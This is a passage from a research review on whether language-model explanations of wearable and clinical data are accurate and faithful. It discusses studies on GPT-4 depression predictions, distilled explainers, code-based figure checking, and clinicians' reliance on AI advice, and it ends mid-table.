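When the researchers added the official criteria for depression to the prompt, PaLM 2 fell to 44 correct answers and GPT-4 to 46. GPT-4 answered yes in up to 89 of 90 cases (98.9 percent). If both GPT-4 figures come from the same run, it must have answered yes for all 45 students labeled "yes" and for 44 of the 45 labeled "no".

The only change to the prompts was the added criteria, which were the same for every student. GPT-4's verdict therefore seems to have depended mainly on text unrelated to the individual student.

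GPT-4 may have used the figures but applied a very low threshold for depression. The criteria mention symptoms such as disturbed sleep and fatigue, and nearly every month of data includes a bad night or an inactive day. A tester could check this by inventing a student who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps seven and a half hours every day, with equally steady readings in the other columns. If GPT-4 still answered yes, the readings would have had little effect on its answer. A no would mean that it used the data but with a low threshold.

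### Seventy explanations from GPT-4

Englhardt and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-3.5 to reason like GPT-4 by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples. GPT-4 wrote explanations for data outside the test set, and the researchers kept those with the right verdict and no numerical errors. They trained GPT-3.5 on 70 of these, half from each label. Its score on the test set rose from 45 to 51 out of 90 (56.7 percent), one less than GPT-4's.

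It is unclear whether GPT-3.5 learned to use the data or only to imitate GPT-4's style. It stopped answering "No" every time, but half of its examples ended in yes, and a model could learn from them to answer yes about half the time without using the table. Such a model would get 45 right on average, and 51 or more about one time in eight.

Selecting explanations with the right verdict was also a weak filter. Suppose that GPT-4 really recognized a share s of the cases and guessed the rest, and that it was as accurate on the training data as on the test set. Then

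s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.578, and s = 0.156.

The model would have recognized the case in only 27 percent of its right verdicts (0.156 out of 0.578). The other 73 percent would be lucky guesses, each with an explanation that sounded as if it led to the answer.

Two more training runs could help settle the question. In one, GPT-3.5 would learn from the same 70 explanations, each paired with the wrong student's table. The style and mix of verdicts would stay the same, but the model could learn nothing about how the verdicts relate to the data. If it still scored about 51, the original gain would have come from imitation. In the other run, GPT-3.5 would learn from the 70 tables and verdicts alone, which would show whether the explanations had contributed anything.

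These comparisons would need a larger test set. It takes about 440 cases to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 56.7 percent from 50 percent. Only 474 samples in the researchers' data had PHQ-4 scores of either 0 or above 5, and at least 70 of those would be needed for training, leaving at most 404 for testing.

A better classification score would not show whether the text had improved either, though the swap test described earlier could check that. The 15 graders scored the fine-tuned model's text, but the researchers discuss only the grades for GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

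### Teaching small models to explain table rows

In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a larger model's explanations, using about 40,000 rows per classification task instead of 70. The tasks were to predict people's income, loan defaults, the occupations of dating-site users and whether diabetes patients would return to hospital.

In the ordinary version of this training, the larger model, or teacher, receives a row with its correct label and writes an unconstrained explanation of the label. The small model, or student, then learns to produce the explanation and the label from the row alone. In the example Liang and colleagues print, a student trained this way gave the wrong answer and wrote fluent text based on general assumptions about borrowers, much like the generic reasoning of GPT-3.5.

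In their own version, the teacher also gets summary statistics for each class, such as averages and quartiles, and 16 similar rows drawn evenly from the classes, while the student still gets only the row. The teacher has to discuss the row's values, then the statistics, then the similar rows.

Liang and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On loan defaults, three student models scored 19.9–23.7 with ordinary training and 25.1–26.3 with the new version. On occupations, the scores rose from 44.8–51.9 to 54.2–56.1.

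The researchers also gave the teacher the extra evidence without telling it how to organize the explanation. One student, Qwen3-8B, then scored 53.1 on income, compared with 61.4 for ordinary training and 65.7 for the full method. Without the required structure, the teacher sometimes wrote little more than that most similar cases had the same label. All three versions used the same rows and labels, so the content of the explanations must have affected what the students learned. Compared with the Washington result, this is better evidence that a student can learn more than a style, although Liang and colleagues did not try pairing explanations with the wrong rows.

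The students also quoted figures accurately. A checking model with access to the correct statistics reviewed three students' explanations for 100 rows from each of four data sets and found 15 errors among 69,073 cited numbers. At least 98.75 percent of the explanations must therefore have been free of numerical errors, compared with 75 percent of GPT-4's in the Washington study. But the students had an easier task, because each prompt contained fewer than 20 values, compared with 420 for GPT-4.

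Many of the cited numbers were not in the prompt. One student model wrote that a document flag appeared in 77.8 percent of defaults and 70.4 percent of other loans. It had memorized these statistics during training and could repeat them for any applicant. The statistics help a reader see whether the applicant is unusual, which GPT-4's explanations did not do. However, an error rate that includes them is a weaker measure of how well the student model reads a new table.

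High accuracy doesn't make the explanations faithful either. The teacher received the correct label and had to explain why it was plausible. The student learned to write the same kind of justification for labels it had to predict itself. When Liang and colleagues removed the conclusion from the students' explanations, GPT-5.5 could still infer the prediction in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The explanations therefore fit the predictions, but the students might have made the same predictions without them. Liang and colleagues warn that students may also copy "plausible but unsupported justifications" from the teacher.

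### Does size make explanations more faithful?

Mayne and colleagues compared models within the same family, which tests the idea about size more directly. They measured normalized gain, the share of an observer's prediction errors that a model's explanations remove. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Family | Models, from smaller to larger | Normalized gain |
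|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 billion | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 billion | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4% |

The gain rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen family, but most of the rise comes before 14 billion parameters. In the Gemma family, the gain jumps between 1 and 4 billion parameters, with no clear increase after that. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model has the highest gain in the study, above Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The proprietary models show no clear trend.

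Mayne and colleagues conclude that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering much above a modest level of capability. Consistent with this, the smallest Qwen and Gemma models gave seriously misleading explanations, ones that misled all five observers, in 15.1 and 12.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.8 to 8.8 percent for the larger models listed in the paper. More room to reason helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all.

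Part of the weakness of very small models may come from erratic answers rather than from their explanations, but the researchers measured this effect for only two of the larger models.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect of model size. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a text, which was either a film review or a pair of sentences in which one might follow from the other. The model then edited the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and classified the edited version. For example, it might change "dull" to "engaging" in a negative film review.

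On the film reviews, the smallest Llama model changed its own answer in 4.2 percent of cases and the largest in 89.3 percent. For the Qwen models, the rate rose from 12.4 to 87.3 percent. Across all the experiments, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Here too, success rates sometimes levelled off as models grew, which that average does not show. On the film reviews, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 90.0 percent of cases, about the same as the one with 70 billion. Qwen's success rate stopped rising at 32 billion on both kinds of text. The sentence pairs were harder for Llama, whose rate rose from 63.4 percent at 8 billion to 88.5 percent at 70 billion.

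The test may also measure skill at the task more than self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed using only general knowledge of film reviews. Giving each edit to a second model would help separate this skill from self-knowledge. An edit that changes only the answer of the model that wrote it is better evidence of self-knowledge than one that changes both models' answers.

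Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits then matched the evidence marked by human readers more closely but were not much more faithful. Their success rate, averaged over both tasks and all ten models, was 63 percent, compared with 62 percent for the plain prompt. For the two largest Qwen models, the rate fell on both tasks.

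These film-review results are hard to apply to wearable data because a table of numbers has no words like "dull" that signal the answer. When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked for the smallest change to numerical cases that would change the answer, large models such as o3 usually failed. The film-review task is similar only in that it also asks for a small edit that changes the answer.

A smaller model can also appear to do better. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of epistemic overreach, Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest scores under both prompts. It is smaller than the Qwen model in that audit, and OpenAI has not published the size of the third model, GPT-5-nano. But Llama's low scores may simply reflect vague text. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters might have scored just as low, so a comparison across model families can't isolate the effect of size.

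None of these later studies repeats the Washington grading. Only Liang and colleagues checked quoted figures, and they did so in models they had trained for each table. The 75 percent result therefore applies to GPT-4 with one kind of prompt, and these studies give no comparable figure for its successors.

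## Calculating and checking the figures outside the model

Ordinary code can calculate the averages and trends and find the outliers, so that the language model only has to put them into words. Software can also check the finished text against the table and flag any figure that doesn't match.

Long records usually have to be processed outside the model. *HiMe* (2026), a wearable-data system that people can run on their own hardware, gives its model tools for querying a database because the raw readings are too long for the model to take in at once.

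### Answering questions with code

*Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes PHIA, an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. In PHIA, the model writes a short plan, runs Python code or a web search, reads the result, and then either plans another step or answers. It generally receives the code's output, not the raw table.

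In one printed example, a user asks how to feel more awake during the day. The model searches for general advice, then writes code to analyze the user's sleep. The user averages 446 minutes a night, or about 7.4 hours, and sleeps under seven hours on 30 percent of nights. The model recommends more sleep and regular exercise.

To measure accuracy, the researchers wrote question templates with matching code, which gave them 4,000 questions with known answers. The questions were about four synthetic users, whose data was generated to resemble real wearable records. The researchers compared PHIA with a model that wrote code only once and a model that read the data as a Markdown table, much as GPT-4 did in the Washington study.

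| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read the table as text and work out the answer | 22% |
| Write code once | 74% |
| PHIA: plan, write code, read the result, continue if needed | 84% |

Code accounts for most of the improvement. Answers had to match to two decimal places, so 2.53 was wrong if the true value was 2.54.

The 22 percent is compatible with the Washington finding that three quarters of GPT-4's responses had no wrong figures, because the tasks differed. GPT-4 could choose which figures to cite and mostly needed to copy them, while many of PHIA's questions required a calculation, such as average deep sleep over 14 days. The models were also different, and a newer one might do better without code.

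PHIA still got 16 percent of the questions wrong. Some coding mistakes are easy to notice because the program stops with an error message. This happened in 19 percent of PHIA's responses that used code, compared with 40 percent for the model that wrote code only once. Mistakes that don't stop the program, such as averaging the wrong week, are more dangerous because the code returns a precise figure with no warning.

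Heydari, Gu and colleagues at Google (2026) later tested a similar agent in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, using data from a study of 1,165 people. The agent planned the statistical analysis before writing the code. Its code passed 75.5 percent of the experts' tests on the first attempt, compared with 58.4 percent for Gemini alone. Up to five rounds of correction raised the agent's pass rate only to 79.0 percent.

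The biggest improvement was in checking whether there was enough usable data to answer the question. The agent's plans scored 66.5 percent on this, compared with 5.3 percent for Gemini alone. Such checks would have helped with the student in Zhu and colleagues' audit who supposedly slept 25.67 hours in a day, because one line of code can reject any reading above 24 hours before the model tries to explain it.

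A calculation can be done correctly and still be a poor choice. In the invented five-day table, the person slept about seven hours on four nights and 4.0 hours on the other. The average, 6.44 hours, makes it look as if they regularly sleep slightly too little. The median, 7.0 hours, together with the one outlier would describe the five nights better. PHIA's 4,000 questions mostly specified the calculation, so the 84 percent result is weak evidence of whether the model can choose a suitable one.

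### Putting the statistics in the prompt

The model doesn't need to write any code if another program calculates the statistics in advance. In *Making Sense of Sensors*, Rico and Larson (2026) tested this on a year of synthetic readings from household water tanks. They note that models often give generic, inaccurate or poorly grounded responses to raw sensor data. They added statistical summaries, a description of the sensors and information about how households use water to the prompt.

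The responses became clearer and better grounded, with fewer invented details and contradictions of the data. This is encouraging, but the result reflects all three additions together, so it isn't clear evidence that the statistics alone helped. Also, three language models did the scoring, and water use is easier to interpret than mood.

### A recent system that reads the raw days

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models daily readings without calculating statistics first, and asks them whether a student's depression or anxiety has improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire. The two questionnaires are at least 50 days apart, and the models receive readings from the 14 days before each. For GLOBEM, there are 59 measures, or 1,652 daily values per student.

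Separate agents interpret sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use, each with a summary of relevant research. Another agent combines their interpretations. A final agent estimates how the student would now answer the questionnaire, compares this with the earlier score and writes a rationale. All the agents run on the same model (GPT-5.4 in the main experiment) without further training.

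| Data set and symptoms | OAK-Mind | Best trained conventional method | Always "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBEM, depression | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| GLOBEM, anxiety | 45% | 44% | 42% |
| College Experience, depression | 52% | 48% | 40% |
| College Experience, anxiety | 48% | 47% | 35% |

The largest advantage over a trained method, 9 points, is about 11 of GLOBEM's 124 test students. In CollegeExperience, 4 points is fewer than two students out of 40. When GPT-5.4 received the same information in a single prompt, it scored the same on depression as always answering "stable" would, so it probably gave that answer nearly every time. Dividing up the task evidently changed the model's predictions.

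Ji and colleagues state that they evaluated only the predictions, and that further work must examine whether the explanations are accurate and faithful. Better predictions don't show that they are, partly because the system also receives the student's earlier score. A student who starts at zero can't improve, and one who starts near the maximum has little room to get worse. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from this score alone, even when the explanation is about sleep. The researchers tested several reduced versions of the system, but none without the sensor readings.

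Code could at least check whether the narratives match the data. If a narrative describes a student's sleep as more regular than before, a program can calculate how much it varied in each 14-day period and compare the two.

### Checking a finished sentence

A program that checks figures in finished text has four steps:

1. Extract each figure with its unit, the quantity it describes and its date or period.
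2. Look up the value in the table, or recompute it if it is an average, a total or a difference.
3. Compare the two values, allowing for rounding.
4. Flag any figure that doesn't match, and any that the program can't connect to a quantity and date.

A reasonable rounding tolerance is half a unit in the last decimal place. For a figure with d decimals, the rule is

|stated value − correct value| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ.

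Suppose a model describes the invented table with the sentence "Sleep averaged 6.4 hours and fell to 4.0 hours on day 4." Both figures have one decimal place, so the tolerance is 0.05.

| Figure | Quantity and period | Correct value | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Average sleep, days 1 to 5 | 6.44 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 4.0 | Sleep, day 4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | Flag |

The short night was on day 3. A program that only searched the sleep column for 4.0 would find it there and wrongly accept the sentence, so it has to extract the date as well. If the date doesn't match, finding 4.0 elsewhere in the column suggests that the model got the date wrong and not the value.

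A loose tolerance would hide some errors of this kind. The four ordinary nights range from 6.9 to 7.2 hours, so a check with a half-hour tolerance would accept the figure for any one of them in place of any other.

Extracting the claims is the hardest step. "Sleep averaged 6.4 hours" has no time period, and checking "about 8,000 steps on most days" requires a rule for "about" and another for "most". Simple programs can extract claims from text in a fixed format, but free prose usually requires a language model, which can make mistakes too.

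Liang and colleagues trained small models to explain table rows and used a language model to check the explanations. It compared each quoted statistic with a table of precomputed statistics, and each quoted feature value with the original row. It found 15 errors. A statistic that was wrong in one explanation was not consistently wrong in others, which suggests that the errors were occasional slips.

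Checking the figures by hand is hardly practical at this scale. The 1,200 explanations contained about 58 figures each, so a person checking ten figures every two minutes would need about 230 hours.

The researchers don't report how many errors the checker missed. They could have measured this by changing some correct figures and counting how many of the changes it caught. But even if it missed nine errors out of ten, there would be about 150 in total, or 0.2 percent of the figures.

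The checker also tested claims about patterns in similar past cases, which don't depend on figures. It searched the training data for these patterns and found support in 93 to 99 percent of explanations, depending on the model and data set. So automatic checking can extend beyond numbers as long as there is a record to check against.

### Explaining another program's prediction

A conventional program can also make the prediction, leaving the language model only to explain it. In *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), four conventional models forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. For three of these models, the researchers used SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) to calculate how much each feature contributed to the forecast. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B then explained the forecasts for people without technical knowledge.

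In an illustration from the paper, last week's usage raises a forecast by 0.23, the time of year lowers it by 0.15, and the number of holidays raises it by 0.08.

Suppose SHAP or LIME shows that the season lowered a forecast and that another feature mattered more than holidays. Software can then catch an explanation that gets the sign wrong by saying the season raised the forecast, or the order wrong by calling holidays the main reason. The explanation has to match these calculated values, although they only approximate each feature's influence. When a language model makes its own prediction, there is usually no such record of how it reached the answer.

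The study produced 660 explanations, including some written without any contributions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 rated them from 1 to 5, with an accuracy rating that was meant to reflect whether the text had the right signs and approximate sizes. GPT-4o's explanations averaged 4.73 for accuracy, DeepSeek-R1's 4.71 and Llama's 4.18. No human checked these ratings, and counting wrong signs would have been more informative. The forecasts covered only three weeks in one household.

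Withholding the contributions made surprisingly little difference to the judges' ratings, which averaged 4.24 across four criteria without them and 4.28 with either SHAP or LIME. Without the contributions, a language model had the forecast and the feature values but could only guess which features had mattered. The judges rated these guesses almost as highly as explanations based on the calculated contributions, so a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

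An explanation can be accurate even when the forecast it explains is poor. For the selected weeks, the strongest forecasting model was off by as little as 4 percent and the weakest by as much as 36 percent, but explanations of their forecasts had nearly the same accuracy ratings, 4.56 and 4.50.

Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that chain of thought made the explanations worse, but much of the apparent harm may come from leaving out DeepSeek-R1. They didn't use the chain-of-thought prompts with that model, which reasons by default and had the best overall ratings. The two chain-of-thought prompts averaged 4.17 and 4.01, close to the average of about 4.10 for GPT-4o and Llama together over all prompts.

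### Errors that no number check will catch

A check of the figures would pass "Sleep averaged 6.4 hours because of stress", since 6.4 is correct and the table has no data on stress to compare with the explanation. Calculating the average with code doesn't prevent the unsupported explanation either. Stricter prompts can reduce such claims, but the system needs a separate check for causes.

Correct figures may even make weak advice more convincing. One person who rated PHIA's answers said an answer counted as personalized "as long as there are numerical insights." PHIA's advice to exercise regularly would fit almost anyone, but it came in an answer that correctly reported how little the user slept.

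A number checker also passes sentences that contain no figures, such as "Changes in sleep can affect mood", so it should report how many figures it checked as well as how many failed. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a result of no errors means that all 20 figures in an explanation were correct or that it had no figures to check.

Finally, a correct figure may have had no effect on the answer. This is easier to investigate with agents that use code, because their logs contain the results that the model received. If PHIA's model received only the average and the share of short nights, it can't have based its advice on one particular night. It could still have used neither result and repeated the general advice from its web search.

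A counterfactual test could show whether the model's advice depends on the figure it is given. In PHIA's example, the tester would change the share of short nights from 30 percent to zero before the model reads it, then check whether the model recommends more sleep just as often.

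## What clinicians do with these explanations

A clinician reading a summary of a patient's data has the text, perhaps a chart, and a few minutes, and can't rerun the model on an edited table. Englhardt and colleagues interviewed mental health professionals about how they would use GPT-4's summaries. Later experiments measured how often doctors follow a model when it is wrong.

### An hour with GPT-4 and a month of data

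Englhardt and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians, six with PhDs in clinical psychology and two with master's degrees. The clinicians worked in four US states, in settings that included academic medicine, private practice and community mental health. Each interview was a one-hour video call with a clinical psychologist and a computer science graduate student. The clinicians imagined they had received a month of tracking data before their first meeting with a patient. The data came from students in the GLOBEM dataset with PHQ-4 scores above 5.

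The clinicians first looked at 16 plots, one for each measurement, and pointed out anything they might use in therapy. The interviewers then gave the data to GPT-4 in a live session, using nearly the same prompt as for the graded responses. The clinicians read its answer, commented on it and asked GPT-4 follow-up questions.

Clinicians liked that GPT-4 listed concerns with specific dates, such as days with little sleep or movement. They said they would mention such days to a patient to jog their memory and start a discussion. They also suggested looking for triggers of panic attacks, or for early signs of better sleep when a patient is unsure whether to stay on a medication. Some wanted patients to ask the model questions too.

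One therapist imagined linking a patient's relationship anxiety to the average length of their phone sessions, discussing the link with the patient, and then using that average to judge whether therapy was helping. The therapist, not the model, would be drawing a conclusion that the data may not support.

The clinicians did not want GPT-4 to apply diagnostic labels. One thought it could do less harm by offering "questions for a therapist to ask instead of conclusions." Another could imagine reading GPT-4's text in a hurry before a session, taking it as the answer and never asking what it had missed. One would have used the text as the basis for an intake summary, but others objected that writing notes is part of how they think about a patient.

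### What eight interviews can show

A small set of interviews is a good way to discover concerns. If a share q of therapists would raise a certain concern, the chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen therapists raises it is

1 − (1 − q)⁸.

If a quarter of therapists share a concern, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the eight interviewed holds it. But eight interviews are too few to measure how common an opinion is. Even if all eight had approved of the tool, the true approval rate among therapists could be as low as about 69 percent. The eight had also answered advertisements, so they may have been more interested in the technology than most therapists.

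Englhardt and colleagues report that the clinicians frequently noticed GPT-4's errors, some of which came up when the clinicians asked questions that the data couldn't answer. The researchers doubt that a therapist could notice such errors while also paying attention to a patient. They don't report how many errors the clinicians caught or missed, so the rate behind "frequently" is unclear.

It probably also helped that the clinicians had studied the plots before they saw any text, and that an interviewer was asking for their reactions. The hurried therapist in the example above would read the text first and might never open the plots. None of the eight clinicians used the tool with a real patient, so the interviews don't show whether it improves treatment or leads to worse decisions.

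### Radiologists with three kinds of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group had no help from a model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

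In the table, "followed" means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or its top choice when it gave a list. A range means that the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no help | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
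| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The 12.2-point gain has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two smaller gains could be. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognize when the model is wrong.

The last column supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The reasoning group differed more in how readily it followed right diagnoses, and it followed them even when the explanation was wrong (94.0 percent, against 90.8 percent when the explanation was right). If the radiologists had been checking the reasoning, a faulty explanation should have made them more hesitant.

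GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gap between those two groups of radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. A regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right still favored step-by-step reasoning. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and the list group scored slightly higher (95.8 versus 94.0 percent). They point out that the second analysis drops the cases where advice could have made the most difference.

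The experiment is good evidence that the format of advice matters, and that a list of five diagnoses can lead doctors to accept a wrong first choice. It is weaker evidence that written reasoning exposes errors, because the step-by-step figure for wrong diagnoses comes from only four cases.

### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments have focused on wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

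The planted errors lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by an average of 14.0 points across all six cases (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the cases contained errors. If scores fell only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed recommendations was probably even larger.

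Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced clinicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

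*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports that the reader can look up. 46 physicians made 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their minds.

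With the system's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The risk was concentrated in cases where the physician was initially right and the system was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought at least one did.

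The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgments separated the two groups. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously, although the instructions were to judge the sources separately. The pattern still matters for explanations of health data, where a correct reading from the patient's own table can play the same role as a source, because it is real evidence that appears to support the conclusion.

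A warning from outside the text seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't separate their effects. Both groups saw flawed advice, so the trial also can't show how much of the harm from that advice the warnings prevented.

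Patients may need such warnings more than clinicians do. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment on skin conditions in which explanations made lay participants more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Lay participants found explanations written by a language model especially persuasive. The therapists' idea of letting patients question the model themselves therefore calls for caution, at least when the therapist is not present.

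### Can a doctor judge an answer by its rationale?

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* that written reasoning is useful in medicine because doctors can check it. They had GPT-4 diagnose cases from medical licensing exams, without multiple-choice options, and explain its answers in the styles that doctors learn. A doctor could then look for mistakes of fact or logic in the rationale and decide how much to trust the answer.

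They examined 100 rationales to see whether this would work. Of the wrong answers, 65 percent had a false logical statement in the rationale, compared with 18 percent of the right ones. How useful is that to a doctor? GPT-4's best accuracy on these questions was 78 percent. If the same rates hold for 100 answers at that accuracy, the results are roughly:

| | False statement in rationale | No false statement | Total |
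|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Right answers | 14 | 64 | 78 |

A doctor who found every false statement and accepted only answers whose rationales had none would be wrong 8 times in 72, or 11 percent of the time, instead of 22 percent. But half of the answers this doctor rejected would be right, and a doctor with little time won't find every false statement. Savage and colleagues also say that a sound rationale doesn't guarantee a right answer.

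They also acknowledge that GPT-4 may write its rationale after the fact, in whatever style the prompt requests. Its accuracy was 76 percent with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and between 72 and 78 percent with the four clinical styles, and none of these differences was clearly larger than chance would produce. We would expect this if the style changed little besides the wording, but it doesn't prove that.

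In one of their sample cases, an 80-year-old woman becomes short of breath after hip surgery. She has small spots of bleeding under the skin, a pulse of 135 and an oxygen saturation of 81 percent. The diagnosis is a fat embolism, in which fat enters the bloodstream and blocks vessels in the lungs. If a model's rationale gave her oxygen saturation as 91 percent, the doctor could catch the error by checking the chart. If the rationale correctly gave 81 percent and described it as important, the doctor could confirm the figure but couldn't tell whether it affected the diagnosis. The model might give the same diagnosis at 98 percent, because it associates hip surgery and these spots with fat embolism.

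Some figures in a model's rationale aren't in the patient's chart. Savage and colleagues' worked example for one style of rationale raises the probability of a fat embolism from 0.05 percent to 5, then 10, then 60 percent as it adds findings. A model that imitates this example will produce precise numbers that nothing in the chart can confirm.

### Editing the clinical facts

A tester can find which facts a model doesn't use by changing them. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They edited multiple-choice medical questions by reversing a severity ("acute" to "chronic"), negating a finding, or changing the patient's age or sex. They checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the change and whether its answer changed.

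In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

In 72.9 percent of cases across the 11 models with readable reasoning, the edited fact did not appear in the reasoning and the answer did not change. An unchanged answer is not necessarily a fault, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The omission from the reasoning is more telling, but it also has an innocent explanation in some cases. A doctor might see no reason to comment on a patient's age either if it didn't affect the choice of drug.

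Two other results from the same study are harder to dismiss. The models' accuracy stayed essentially the same when the researchers corrupted the written reasoning and when they left it out entirely. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could study only the answers of GPT-4o and the other proprietary models, so the 72.9 percent figure doesn't cover them.

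*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues that got a similar result with a different method, deleting reasoning steps one at a time. Only about ten percent of the steps changed the model's answer when removed, and removal improved answers about as often as it harmed them. As with edits to the input, deleting a single step will understate its importance if another step contains the same information.

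*Walk the Talk?* (2025) comes closest to testing vital signs. It removed facts from medical exam questions and collected 50 responses per question to account for random variation between runs. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the patient's vital signs on arrival at least 96 percent of the time, although removing them had very little effect on its answers. Because the readings were real, checking them against the patient's chart would not reveal how little they mattered. This is only one question, however, and a model might cite vital signs because they confirm what it had concluded from other facts.

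These tests reword or remove facts but do not change a laboratory value from one number to another. The reason, according to *Walk the Talk?*, is that it is hard to say whether the answer should change when, for example, a measure of heart function goes from 30 to 35. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests contradictory vital signs and inconsistent laboratory values as tests for future research. The review *A rubric landscape* also describes MamaBench, a benchmark with pairs of cases in which a single parameter changes the correct diagnosis, but lists it as a test of counterfactual reasoning, not faithfulness.

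Testers could avoid the problem by moving a value across a threshold on which doctors agree. For example, a blood potassium of 4.1 millimoles per liter is normal, while 6.8 is dangerous and usually needs urgent treatment. A tester could ask whether the patient needs treatment today, give the model each value many times, and sort the results into four groups:

| Reasoning cites the new value | Answer changes | Likely meaning |
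|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model used the value and said so |
| Yes | No | The model copied the value without acting on it |
| No | Yes | The value mattered, but the explanation left it out |
| No | No | The model missed the value |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous for a reader because the text appears to take the numbers into account. The test would also avoid the main weakness of the mountain sickness edits, because an unchanged answer would be clearly wrong here.

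### What each failure costs

When a therapist has a month of a patient's data, the consequences of a bad explanation depend on how it fails. The examples below use the invented five-day table, in which the person slept 4.0 hours and walked 2,100 steps on day 3.

| Failure | Example | Can the chart reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
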